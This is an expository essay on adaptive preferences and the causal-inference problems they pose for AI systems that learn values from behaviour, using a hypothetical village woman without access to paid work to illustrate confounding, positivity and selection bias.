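# Inferring Adaptive Preferences from Observational Data: Causal Identification Problems for AI Systems

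## What are adaptive preferences, and why do they matter to a system that learns values from behaviour?

An adaptive preference is one that a person formed or changed because their options were restricted. Someone who cannot have a thing stops wanting it, and their choices and what they say they want then fit the restriction. Philosophers and economists took up the subject in the 1980s, mostly as a problem for theories that judge how well a person's life is going by how far they get what they want.

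The same difficulty arises for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback. If those people have adapted to a lack of options, the system will learn and act on preferences that the lack of options produced. One conceivable remedy is for the system to estimate the counterfactual preference, the one a person would have if the missing option were open to them. But most of the available data come from ordinary life, where no experimenter decided who got which options. Whether such data can support the estimate is a question about causal inference. The answer depends first on what an adaptive preference is, and the main writers on the subject disagree about that.

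### Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who illustrates it with a fable. A starving fox sees apparently ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour grapes* (1983; online edition 2016), Elster calls the process behind this adaptive preference formation, or adaptive preference change, and the preferences it shapes adaptive preferences. He was arguing against the version of utilitarianism that ranks social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, nobody loses anything if the fox never gets the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference can hardly justify excluding him from them.

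Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who works on the capability approach (which assesses lives by what people are able to do and be), observes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's notion refers only to a process. As she reads him, this process is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Whether the grapes would have been good for the fox is irrelevant. A man who stops wanting a yacht because he cannot have one therefore has an adaptive preference, as does a man who stops wanting enough to eat for the same reason.

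The economist Amartya Sen came to the subject through deprivation. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) lists the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the "tamed housewife", all of whom may have learned to desire little. He argues that satisfying their small desires doesn't show that their lives are going well. He describes the process more than he defines it, writing that the underdog comes to terms with inequality "by bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Unlike Elster, he distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it. A missing desire, Sen writes, "may not reflect any deficiency of valuing, but only an absence of hope". While Elster's fox has changed his opinion of the grapes, Sen's housewife may still value what she no longer lets herself desire, and this might become apparent if she could reflect on it without fear.

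Two years later, in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) applied the idea to how poor households divide food, medical care and work. He grants that it is sensible for people to limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this spares them serious disappointment. But it also helps sustain acute inequalities, which often last by "making allies out of the deprived". He therefore calls it a serious error to treat the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

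Martha Nussbaum, also a philosopher, starts from a list of central human capabilities that a decent political order should make available to everyone. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that many women have not wanted some of the items on the list for themselves, and that some women still do not pursue them. She keeps these items on the list and holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Robeyns reports Nussbaum's definition of adaptive preferences as those of people who do not want items on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. Nussbaum answers part of the charge of paternalism by making capability the political goal, so that a woman must be able to do what is on the list but may choose not to.

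These definitions sort cases differently. A yacht is not a basic entitlement, so for Nussbaum the man who gave up wanting one has no adaptive preference. A woman who out of habit has never thought of wanting an education does have one by Nussbaum's definition, but it is unclear whether Elster's mechanism applies to her, since it starts from a want that one cannot satisfy. Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns quotes, combines a standard of flourishing with a claim about causes. It says that an adaptive preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, arose under conditions that did not favour that flourishing, and is one "we do not think a person would have formed" under better conditions. The last condition is a counterfactual claim that depends on what "we" think, and there is dispute over who may make that judgement about whom.

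The causal definition is easier to use with data, and it is the closest to Elster's. Whether a restriction produced a preference is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Deciding whether the preference is bad for the person also requires a standard of what is good for people or what they are owed.

### A woman in a village without paid work

Suppose a woman lives in a village where no employer hires women. An interviewer asks whether she would like a paid job, and she says she prefers to stay at home. Her behaviour matches her answer, as it must, because there is no job for her to take. At least three different situations would produce the same answer and behaviour.

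On the constrained reading, she wants paid work but knows she cannot have it. She says otherwise because complaining is pointless, or because her mother-in-law is in the room. On the adapted reading, she has stopped wanting paid work, or never came to want it, because it was out of reach. If jobs had been available, she would want one. On the settled reading, she likes the life she has and would decline paid work in any circumstances.

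Robeyns reports three "occupational hazards" that Khader describes for anyone who tries to spot adaptive preferences, and each could lead an observer to misread the village example. An observer may mistake a structural constraint for a psychological one, and so decide that the constrained woman's mind needs attention when her problem is the lack of an employer. An observer may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar setting, and so treat the settled woman as adapted. An observer may also misjudge a trade-off. Suppose the woman would like a wage but has two small children and nobody to leave them with. She may refuse a job without childcare but accept one with it, so which reading fits her depends on whether one imagines restoring the job alone or the job with childcare.

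The interview may also fail to reveal the woman's own preference. Sen discusses other scholars' observation that a typical rural Indian woman might find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing her family's welfare. "I prefer to stay at home" could then be a report on what suits the household. Some writers inferred that the idea of personal welfare has no application in such societies. Sen disagrees, partly because perceptions of individuality vary widely within these societies, and partly because those perceptions change, for instance when women take up paid work outside the home. If he is right, access to the missing option is one of the things that would change her answer.

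### How a value learner infers a reward from her choices

One family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that the inverse method instead takes examples of what people did and infers a reward function that would account for them. This requires assuming that people chose well, or nearly well, by their own standards. Suppose the system observes the village woman for a year. Each day she can work in the house or help in her brother-in-law's field, and she nearly always chooses the house. The system infers that R(house) is greater than R(field). It learns nothing about R(paid work), because paid work was never one of her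 options and any value would fit the record equally well.

Reward models, which developers use to tune chatbots, learn from pairwise comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A neural network then learns to give every answer x a score r(x), so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people pick. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

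P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and when A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. One advantage of this method over watching what people do is that a comparison can include an option that nobody in the village has. The woman could compare two plans for the coming year, one with a sewing job and one without, and her answer would give the system a score for paid work. But she has lived without that option, and if she has adapted to its absence, the score will reflect her adaptation.

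Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, raised this objection. His paper considers what an AI system could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, their intentions and the preferences that their behaviour reveals. He gives three reasons against using revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live, and their preferences are adaptive. On the third point, he quotes a later passage of Sen's on how a life of misfortune and little hope can reconcile a person to deprivation. Such people may want less because they mistakenly believe that less is all they can hope for. A system that responded to preferences alone, "or preferences in combination with expressed intentions", could then act on data that entrenched discrimination has compromised. Because this includes expressed intentions, asking the woman in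 the village what she would like the system to do would not be enough to solve the problem.

Gabriel's argument is philosophical. He does not measure how many preferences are adaptive or how far they mislead any particular system, and his objection would matter little in practice if adaptation turned out to be rare or slight. The argument still shows that accurate prediction is the wrong test, because a value learner could predict every choice the woman makes and still be wrong about what she would want if jobs were available.

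Sen's lectures add two reasons for caution. First, people's choices don't necessarily show what benefits them, even if they have not adapted, because people also choose for the sake of a cause, a country or a relative. Second, Sen argues that the strength of a desire depends on circumstances, because the downtrodden lack the courage to desire what better-placed people desire with easy confidence. A system that offered training places to whoever seemed keenest would therefore pass over the village woman. Sen still accepts that desires can, in some contexts, tell us something about what a person values, and he argues that comparing them across people is distorted rather than impossible.

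Gabriel considers having the system follow the preferences a person would have if they were rational and fully informed, but points out that this requires a corrective filter over observed preferences, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. This correction also differs from the one needed in the village case. Information would help the fox, who is wrong about the grapes. But a woman who has stopped caring about paid work may hold no false belief, and a leaflet about wages in the city might not change what she wants. The counterfactual preference is the one she would have under restored options, with the job actually open to her.

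### Potential outcomes, confounding and identification

In statistical notation, let D = 1 if paid work is open to the woman and D = 0 if it is not. Let Y = 1 if she prefers paid work and Y = 0 if she prefers to stay at home. Her two potential outcomes are Y(0), the preference she has without the option, and Y(1), the preference she would have with it. Each is defined whether or not its condition ever occurs. Each of the three readings of her statement corresponds to a different pair of values for Y(0) and Y(1).

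| Reading | Y(0), without jobs | Y(1), with jobs | What the interviewer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 1 | "I prefer to stay at home" |
| Adapted | 0 | 1 | "I prefer to stay at home" |
| Settled | 0 | 0 | "I prefer to stay at home" |

Better interviewing could help with the constrained case. There the recorded answer differs from Y(0), a preference she already has, and a private conversation with someone she trusts might bring it out. No such conversation is sure to separate the adapted woman from the settled one. Both sincerely prefer to stay at home, and they differ only in Y(1), which does not occur while the village has no jobs. A memory of once having wanted a job would be a clue, but a woman who grew up without the option may have no such memory. (Even a change from 0 to 1 after jobs arrive would need interpreting, since she might have learned something new about work,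 a contrast that Elster also draws.)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one woman, so the obvious approach is to look at other women who have the option. Suppose a second village has a garment factory that hires women, and half the women there say they prefer paid work, compared with 20% in the first village. This 30-point difference does not by itself establish that the lack of jobs has suppressed the preference in 30% of the first village's women.

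However, this comparison may not measure adaptation at all, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of women who went to secondary school prefer paid work, compared with 10% of those who did not, and these shares are the same whether or not jobs are available. In the factory village, 80% of the women went to secondary school, and the owner built there partly because he wanted workers who could read. In the first village, 20% did. The share who prefer paid work is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% in the factory village and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% in the first. The whole 30-point gap comes from schooling, and none of it from adaptation. Schooling is a confounder, a factor that influences both which options people have and what they prefer.

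The same doubt arises with real data. Robeyns cites an analysis by Tania Burchardt of the 1970 British Cohort Study, a survey that follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to continue in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. Adaptation would produce that pattern, but so would poor earlier schooling that made further study less rewarding, or a family that needed another wage. Robeyns also cites David Clark, a development scholar, who thinks the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support and is not always easy to interpret. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real. She thinks large datasets can show whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, but will not always show whether one can "launder" the data to remove the adaptation.

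Whether such cleaning is possible is a question of identification. Data identify a quantity when, together with stated assumptions, they allow only one value for it. Otherwise, several values remain possible however large the sample grows. Having too little data is a different problem. Suppose a researcher interviews 100 women in villages like the first one, all of them answer honestly, and 20 say they prefer paid work. The margin of error on that 20% is about 8 percentage points either way. With 10,000 interviews, it falls to about 0.8. More interviews therefore give a more precise estimate of the share who prefer paid work now.

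Interviewing more women, however, cannot reveal what share would prefer paid work if jobs were open. If all the women who prefer to stay at home have adapted, every woman in the village would prefer to work once jobs were available. If they are all settled, the share would stay at 20%, assuming the arrival of jobs puts nobody off. Every woman would give the same survey answers in both cases.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of this problem, which Gabriel takes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two early researchers on the method. They called it degeneracy, meaning that for any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. One of these gives every outcome the same reward, so that everything a person might do is equally good. Gabriel adds that it may be impossible to choose among the candidates without controversial assumptions about human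 rationality. The village example adds a second problem, because even a perfect estimate of the woman's present reward function would cover only what she wants without jobs. Recording more of her days, or training a larger model on them, makes the estimate of Y(0) more precise but does not help to estimate Y(1). For that, the system needs either data on people who did gain the option, along with a reason to think they are comparable to her, or an assumption that takes the place of such data.

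## What would have to be estimated, and why do observed choices not supply it?

Anyone who wants to know how a lack of options has affected someone's preferences first has to write down the estimand, the exact quantity that a study or system is trying to estimate. For one woman i, it is the difference between two potential outcomes:

τ(i) = Y(i, restored) − Y(i, restricted)

As before, Y is 1 if she prefers paid work and 0 if she prefers to stay at home. So τ is 1 − 0 = 1 for the adapted woman, 1 − 1 = 0 for the constrained woman, and 0 − 0 = 0 for the settled woman. The restricted term refers to her present life. The restored term is harder to define because "restored" can mean several things.

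### Three meanings of "restored options"

Suppose that in a village of 100 women, where no employer hires women, 90 say honestly and in private that they prefer to stay at home. A factory that hires women might open there today, or it might have opened ten years ago, giving the women time to learn the trade and arrange their households around a second wage. It might also have been there since before they were born, in which case they would have grown up expecting to work, and perhaps stayed at school longer and married later. Some invented figures show how much the number who prefer to stay at home could differ between these cases.

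| Meaning of "restored" | Women out of 100 who would prefer paid work | Change from the present 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs open today | 15 | 5 |
| Jobs have been open for ten years | 30 | 20 |
| Jobs were open from childhood | 60 | 50 |

Each row is a separate estimand, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A value learner deciding whether to tell a forty-year-old woman about a vacancy needs the figure for jobs that open today. A planner who might build a factory would want the ten-year figure. Khader's definition of an adaptive preference, which depends on what preferences a person would have formed under better conditions, seems to require the childhood figure. That figure explains how the woman's preferences formed and may be a fair forecast of what her daughter will want. It does not forecast the effect of anything the system could do for the woman herself, because nobody can change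 her childhood.

### Consistency

Causal inference relies on consistency, the assumption that the outcome researchers observe for a person who receives treatment d is her potential outcome under d, or Y = Y(d) for everyone with D = d. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) call this assumption deceptively simple, because it requires D = 1 to refer to one well-defined treatment, or to several versions that all have the same effect. In their example, Zeus would survive a heart transplant if Asclepios operated and die if Hygieia did. The effect of a heart transplant on Zeus therefore has no single value unless the surgeon is specified.

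Defining D = 1 as only "paid work is open to her" has the same defect. Suppose a dataset covers two factory villages of 100 women each, and that without a factory the women in both would have been just like those in the first village. In one, the factory opened last month, and 15 women prefer paid work. In the other, it has always been there, and 60 do. A system that enters D = 1 for all 200 women will find that 75 of them, or 37.5%, prefer paid work, and will estimate the effect of restored options at 27.5 percentage points. None of the three rows in the table gives that number. If the dataset had included more villages with new factories, the estimate would have been lower, even with every woman's preferences the same.

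Access from childhood is an especially awkward treatment because it works slowly and through other people. Lonati, Lalive and Efferson (2024), in *Identifying culture as cause*, discuss the same difficulty with culture, which people learn from parents and peers and researchers cannot hand out. They compare it with resting to cure a headache. Resting could mean closing one's eyes for two minutes or staying in bed for two days, and a study that lumps these together has no clear result. They still think researchers can ask causal questions about culture if they name the particular belief or norm they mean, and they add that how much vagueness is acceptable depends on the study's question.

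Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, rejects part of this argument. Critics of research on obesity and mortality had claimed that this research violates consistency, because different ways of changing a person's weight may affect survival differently. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl grants that body mass index is a crude proxy for many bodily factors, but he denies that the difficulty of measuring those factors affects whether their effect is well defined. By the same reasoning, a woman's full history of access to work has a definite effect on her preferences, even if a dataset records it only as yes or no. The two sides disagree about what counts as a cause, but on either view the yes-or-no entry is inadequate, because the system needs to know when work became available to her and on what terms.

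Hernán and Robins recommend describing the randomised experiment one would run if one could, which they call the target trial. For the village, the description would cover which women take part, what the job pays, how far away it is, whether it comes with childcare, how long it stays open and when the interviewer returns. No description is complete, but some details can be left out because experts agree that they make no difference, such as which way people run round the park in an exercise trial. Hernán and Robins admit that the experts could be wrong.

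The description must also specify who else gets the option. The usual definition of a potential outcome assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on what happens to others. That assumption is doubtful here. If the factory hires only one woman in a village where no other woman has worked for a wage, she may face gossip that she would avoid if it hired thirty. Her preference under restored options then depends on her neighbours' options as well as her own.

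### One woman and the average

Even when the treatment is clear, no one can observe τ for an individual, because she lives under only one condition. The average of τ over a population equals the share who would prefer paid work if they had the option minus the share who would prefer it if they did not, and data on different people can sometimes supply both shares. With the childhood figures, the average is 60% − 10% = 50 percentage points.

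We cannot tell from this average how many women have adapted. Perhaps 50 of the 90 women who now prefer home would have wanted paid work, and the 10 who already want it would have wanted it anyway. Or perhaps none of those 10 would have wanted it if they had grown up beside a noisy factory, in which case 60 of the 90 must have adapted to give the same total. Any number from 50 to 60 fits the average, and even a perfect experiment would not narrow the range, because we would still see each woman under only one condition. Hernán and Robins give a starker example, in which 10 of Zeus's 20 relatives would die with a transplant and 10 would die without one. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six people and save six others.

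A value learner that serves one woman would ideally estimate τ for her. From these figures, it could infer only that between 50 and 60 of the 90 women who gave her answer have adapted, so the chance that she is one of them is between 56% and 67%. Her age or schooling might make this estimate more precise, but it would still describe women who resemble her.

### Choices, stated ideals and satisfaction

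So far Y has stood for a preference, as if there were one way to record it. Researchers might instead record what people choose, what they say they would ideally have, or how satisfied they are with their lives. In a village without jobs, the three kinds of women would probably look like this:

| Measure | Constrained | Adapted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Home | Home | Home |
| Ideal, stated in private | Paid work | Home | Home |
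| Satisfaction with life at home | Probably low | Probably high | High |

Stated ideals and satisfaction both help to find the constrained woman. None of the measures separates the adapted woman from the settled one.

A choice depends on the terms offered as well as on what the person wants, so a woman who turns down a factory job may be objecting to the wage or deferring to her husband. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that an AI system that records choices may also have helped shape the preferences behind them.

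A question about ideals can cover options that nobody has, but the woman answering it has to imagine those options herself. She may picture a job that starts on Monday, with nobody to mind the children, while the researcher means a life in which women have always worked.

Measuring satisfaction does not involve asking a woman to rank the options, and her satisfaction can move in the opposite direction from her wishes. Suppose the factory opens, she begins to want a job there, and the manager turns her down. Her satisfaction has fallen, so by that measure opening the factory harmed her, even though her stated ideal shows that it brought out a new wish for paid work. Combining the three meanings of "restored" with the three measures gives nine possible estimands, and their effects can differ in sign.

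### A village where nobody has the option

Suppose the researcher settles on one of the nine: stated ideals, with jobs open from childhood. The data are the 100 interviews, in which 90 women said they prefer home. One modeller assumes that each woman's ranking of home and paid work is fixed. This fixed-taste model predicts that 90 would prefer home under restored options too. Another modeller assumes that the lack of jobs has suppressed the wish to work in 50 of the women, so this adaptation model predicts 40. Both models have the form

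P(prefers home) = 0.90 − b × D

with b = 0 in the fixed-taste model and b = 0.50 in the adaptation model. But D is 0 for every woman in the village, so b × D is 0 whatever b is. Both models give each woman a 90% chance of preferring home, and both therefore fit the interviews perfectly. So does any other value of b from −0.10 to 0.90, which covers every possible result from all 100 women preferring home to none.

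The usual checks, such as testing the two models on interviews held back from training, do not help because both models will do equally well. A trained system would still contain some value for b. Many training methods penalize coefficients for being far from zero, and nothing in these data favors a different value, so such a method would return b = 0. The system would then predict 90, and a user could easily mistake this for a finding that the women's tastes are stable, when it resulted only from the penalty.

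The condition that fails here is positivity, which requires every kind of person to have some chance of appearing in the data under each set of options. If L stands for the characteristics that a researcher needs to adjust for, such as age and schooling, positivity requires

P(D = d | L = l) > 0

for both values of d and for every l that occurs in the population. In the village, P(D = 1) is zero for everybody. The researcher would need the average answer of women who have the option, and there are no such women to average over. At least the failure is easy to detect, because a researcher can often check positivity by counting who appears under each condition.

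It can also fail for one version of the treatment and hold for another. If the only factory in the region opened ten years ago, the data include women with ten years of access but no adult women who have had access since childhood. Hernán and Robins describe a similar gap in a study whose protocol calls for surgeons who have done at least ten transplants, when every surgeon in the data has done between five and nine. An analyst could assume that the missing experience makes no difference, which they consider arguable for surgeons who have done at least five operations and hard to defend for surgeons who have done only one. Treating ten years of access as equivalent to access since childhood would require the same kind of assumption, and the invented figures of 30 and 60 women show how large a difference it could hide.

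Researchers have begun to state these conditions for AI preference data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a prompt and two candidate answers as the treatment, and a person's label as the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every pair they might have seen, but the data contain only the label for the pair they did see. Consistency then means that the recorded label is the potential label for that pair, and positivity means that every pair has some chance of being shown. In the village, a developer could satisfy positivity by showing the women every possible pair of plans for the coming year, including plans with a factory job. All the labels would still come from women who had grown up without one, because changing the questions does not change the respondents' histories.

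Once some women have the option, b affects the fit and a comparison becomes possible, though confounders may bias the comparison badly.

### Lasting differences or the effects of the past

Another approach is to follow the same people over time. People who have worked before are more likely to work later, and those who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two explanations for such patterns. Past experience may change a person's later preferences, prices or constraints, which he calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, which economists call heterogeneity, and these differences may affect both past and later outcomes. Heckman calls the resulting pattern spurious state dependence. Adaptation to a lack of options would be a form of true state dependence, and a settled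 preference for home would be part of heterogeneity.

Heckman explains the contrast with urns. Each person draws a ball every year, and a red ball means she works. In one scheme, the urns hold different mixtures and each person puts her ball back, so her chances never change. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, so working makes later work more likely. The two schemes can produce similar work histories. Suppose half the women have a 90% chance of working in any year and half have a 10% chance, whatever they did before. Of those who worked last year, 82% will work this year, compared with 18% of those who did not, a gap of 64 points even though past work has no effect on anyone's chances.

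A survey from a single year is even less informative. Heckman credits the economist Yoram Ben-Porath with observing that such data on women's employment fit two opposite extremes. If 40% of women are working, every woman may have a 40% chance of working each year, or 40% may always work while the rest never do. Surveying the same women a year later would distinguish the two cases, since 16% would work in both years in the first and 40% in the second.

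To separate true from spurious state dependence, the researcher needs a longer record and a model that gives every woman her own starting level. In its simplest form, her chance of working in a given year is

φ(i) + δ × (number of earlier years in which she worked)

where φ(i) is her own lasting tendency to work and δ is the effect of past work. If the researcher leaves out φ(i) and uses one average for everybody, δ comes out too high, because the women with a strong tendency to work are also the ones with many years of work behind them. In Heckman's own estimates for married American women, which used a more flexible model, this error was large. For women past their childbearing years, the coefficient on recent work was 0.136 when he allowed for lasting differences and 1.46 when he ignored them, more than ten times as high. For women aged 30 to 44 he found no clear evidence that recent work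 affected current employment at all.

These results are a reason not to read persistence as adaptation. But Heckman's method can also miss adaptation that has occurred. It assumes that the unmeasured variables "cause but are not caused by prior choices", which he could not test. A taste for paid work is one of these unmeasured variables. If years at home weaken a woman's taste for work, her past has caused part of what the model treats as her lasting tendency, and the model will count her adaptation as heterogeneity. Heckman acknowledges that if the assumption is false, apparent evidence of lasting differences may be evidence of state dependence. Preferences may therefore have adapted even if δ is small.

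Later economists have tried to rely on weaker assumptions by estimating a range. According to *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024), Alexander Torgovitsky found that state dependence accounts for at least 30–40% of four-month persistence in unemployment among high-school-educated American men. This rules out the view that lasting differences explain all of the persistence. But the model in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), which uses repeated observations of the same people, would attribute persistence to stable differences even if it came from state dependence or from changes in the people themselves. A test can reject the model's assumptions without showing which of these caused the persistence.

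All of these methods depend on people who move in and out of the state in question. In the village without jobs, no woman does paid work in any year, so following the women for thirty years would give 3,000 yearly observations, all with D = 0.

### Explaining changed behaviour with fixed tastes

Suppose a factory does open, and twenty years later most women in the village want to work there. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists should resist the natural conclusion that preferences have changed in cases like this. They propose to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, defined broadly to include people's time, knowledge and skills.

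Their leading example is a person who listens to more and more good music. In their model, she values music appreciation, M, rather than hours of listening as such. She produces M from her time and from a stock of "music capital", the training and experience that help her enjoy what she hears. Her utility is U(M, Z), where Z stands for everything else. Each hour of listening adds to her stock, so she later needs less time to produce each unit of appreciation. She therefore consumes more of it, and an onlooker would say that she has acquired a taste for music, although U has stayed the same.

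The same reasoning applies to paid work. Suppose a woman cares about income, company and the respect of her neighbours. When the factory opens, she is slow at the machines and knows nobody there. At home she is skilled and has friends next door, so she prefers to stay home. After some years of practice she earns more and has friends at the factory, so she now prefers the job, even though she wants income, company and respect just as much as before.

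On this account, the three meanings of "restored" would produce different answers even if nobody's tastes ever changed. Stigler and Becker argue that people respond little at first to an unexpected change because they need time to build the relevant knowledge and skills. They also expect a permanent change to affect the young more than the old, who have invested in skills suited to the old conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. On this view, one might expect changes of 5, 20 and 50 women.

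Stigler and Becker hold fixed only a woman's tastes for what home and paid work bring her, so her ranking of the two can change as her skills do. The fixed-taste model held that ranking itself constant and predicted 90, whereas Stigler and Becker's theory could predict 40 as easily as the adaptation model does. Which account is true may not matter if a value learner only has to forecast what the women would choose under restored options, but it does matter for whether their present preferences are adaptive in Elster's sense. A woman who prefers home because she has no factory skills has not given up a desire because she couldn't satisfy it, and an offer of training might change her preference.

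One test would be to offer paid training and see whether preferences move only as skills improve. But if they moved sooner, a defender of fixed tastes could point to some other kind of capital, such as familiarity with the idea of women working. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Given enough unobserved skills and costs, almost any change in behaviour is compatible with constant tastes. Researchers later proved a related result for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The developers of a value learner therefore have to decide for themselves which changes in a person count as changes in her values and which as changes in her circumstances.

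## How do confounding and selection into opportunity distort the estimate?

Suppose 1,000 women grow up in a region where only one town has employers who hire women. Wherever they lived, 400 of them (the career-inclined) would prefer paid work and the other 600 (the home-inclined) would prefer to stay at home, so the true effect of access to jobs on preferences is zero. But the career-inclined women make more effort to get to the town, and they reach it with probability 0.75. The home-inclined women, who mostly go there to marry or to join relatives, reach it with probability 0.25.

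| | Career-inclined | Home-inclined | Share who prefer paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the town | 300 | 150 | 300/450 = 66.7% |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 450 | 100/550 = 18.2% |

If jobs came to the women outside the town, the share who prefer paid work would stay at 18%. An interviewer who compares the two places finds a gap of just over 48 points in that share, and might conclude that a lack of jobs has suppressed the wish to work in about half of the women outside the town. A value learner trained on the same interviews would predict that 67% of those women would prefer paid work if jobs came to them.

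This is selection into opportunity, in which people with certain preferences come to have more options. In the earlier example of the factory village, schooling influenced both access and preferences, so a researcher who had recorded schooling could have compared women with the same amount of it. Here, the inclination that takes women to the town is nearly the same as the preference the interviewer is asking about, and no other column in the dataset records it. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) writes this structure as A = f(U, ε₂) and Y = g(A, U, ε₃), where U is a person's hidden type, A is the treatment, Y is the outcome and the ε terms are chance. The researcher observes A and Y but not U. In the town example, A has no effect on Y, yet the two are strongly related because U affects both.

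The observed gap always splits into two parts:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + ( E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] )

The term before the plus sign is the average effect of access on the women who have it. The bracketed term is selection bias, or how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had access. For the 1,000 women, the effect is zero and selection bias accounts for all 48 points. Nobody can compute this bias from the interviews, because it depends on what women in the town would have preferred without jobs.

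### Why people sort themselves, and in which direction

Economists call this the selection problem. According to Heckman (1990), in *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, it arises when some rule other than simple random sampling determines which members of a population end up in the data. The rule may come from the survey's designers or, as in the example, from the decisions of the people they study.

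Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection bias as an omitted variable problem in regression. Researchers see a woman's wage only if she works, and women who work may differ from other women in unmeasured ways. The omitted variable is the average of these unmeasured factors among working women with the same measured characteristics. To correct the bias, he estimates each woman's probability of working from data on all women, uses it to calculate that average, and adds the average to the wage regression. In the usual version, the calculation assumes that the unmeasured factors have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

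The standard explanation of the sorting is the Roy model, named after the economist A. D. Roy, who asked in 1951 whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishers would fish. As the lecture notes *Roy Model Simple Case* explain, each worker has some skill in both occupations but can work in only one, so they choose the one where they expect to earn more. *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* (Heckman, 2021) applies this to paid work and home. A woman takes a job when W − H − C is above zero, where W is the value of her time in paid work, H is its value at home, and C is the cost to her of taking the job.

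It doesn't follow that the women in paid work are the ones who are best at it. Let w and h be a woman's market skill and home skill on a log scale, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution, that a unit of either skill earns the same and that C is zero. Then

average w among women in paid work = μ + λ × (Var(w) − Cov(w, h)) / σ*

where μ is the average of w for all women, σ* is the standard deviation of w − h, and λ is a positive number that shrinks as more women take jobs. Heckman illustrates the model with variances of 1 and 4. Give w the variance of 1 and h the variance of 4, and suppose half the women take jobs, so that λ is about 0.80. With a covariance of 0.5, women in paid work are 0.20 above the overall average in market skill. With a covariance of 1.9, they are 0.66 below it. When the covariance is that high, the same women tend to be good at both, and because home skill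 varies more, the most able women gain the most by staying at home.

Researchers disagree about which case describes real labour markets. In *Selection, investment, and women's relative wages over time*, Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008) applied Heckman's two-step method to American survey data and found that selection into full-time work among women was negative in the 1970s and positive in the 1990s. Bar, Kim and Leukhina argued in the journal *Demography* that the wage equation behind this result was wrong. After correcting it, they found positive selection in the 1970s too, and the share of the gender wage gap's narrowing that they attributed to changing selection fell from 78% to 39%. The estimated direction of selection, as well as its size, can therefore depend on how the analyst specifies the model.

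These studies are about wages, but selection can also be related to preferences, in either direction. *Movers and Stayers*, a study of emigration from Sweden, describes the usual view that emigrants are more able and ambitious than those who stay, and also more motivated and willing to take risks, which researchers rarely observe. Selective migration is also a concern in comparisons of East and West Germans. But jobs may also go to the people who want them least. For example, a government might open factories in the districts where the fewest women work, or poverty might push women into jobs they would rather not have.

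Suppose adaptation is real, and half of the 600 home-inclined women would have preferred paid work if they had grown up with jobs nearby. The true average effect is then 30 points. The table gives the estimate when career-inclined women are more likely to have access, and when the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 are reversed.

| Who is more likely to have access | True effect | Prefer paid work, with access | Prefer paid work, without | Observed gap |
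|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career-inclined women, no adaptation | 0 | 67% | 18% | 48 |
| Career-inclined women, with adaptation | 30 | 83% | 18% | 65 |
| Home-inclined women, with adaptation | 30 | 59% | 67% | −8 |

In the last row, access to jobs has substantially raised the wish to work, but in the comparison it appears to have lowered it. A researcher who assumes that selection always exaggerates adaptation, and so treats the observed gap as an upper limit, would be badly wrong in this case.

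### Choice set confounding

Much of the data that a value learner might use records people's choices from a set of options (the choice set), such as products on a web page, ways of getting to work, or answers to a prompt. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, point out that people's preferences often influence which choice sets they face. For example, a recommender system picks films that it predicts a user will like. Ignoring this influence can bias the estimated preferences, a problem they call choice set confounding.

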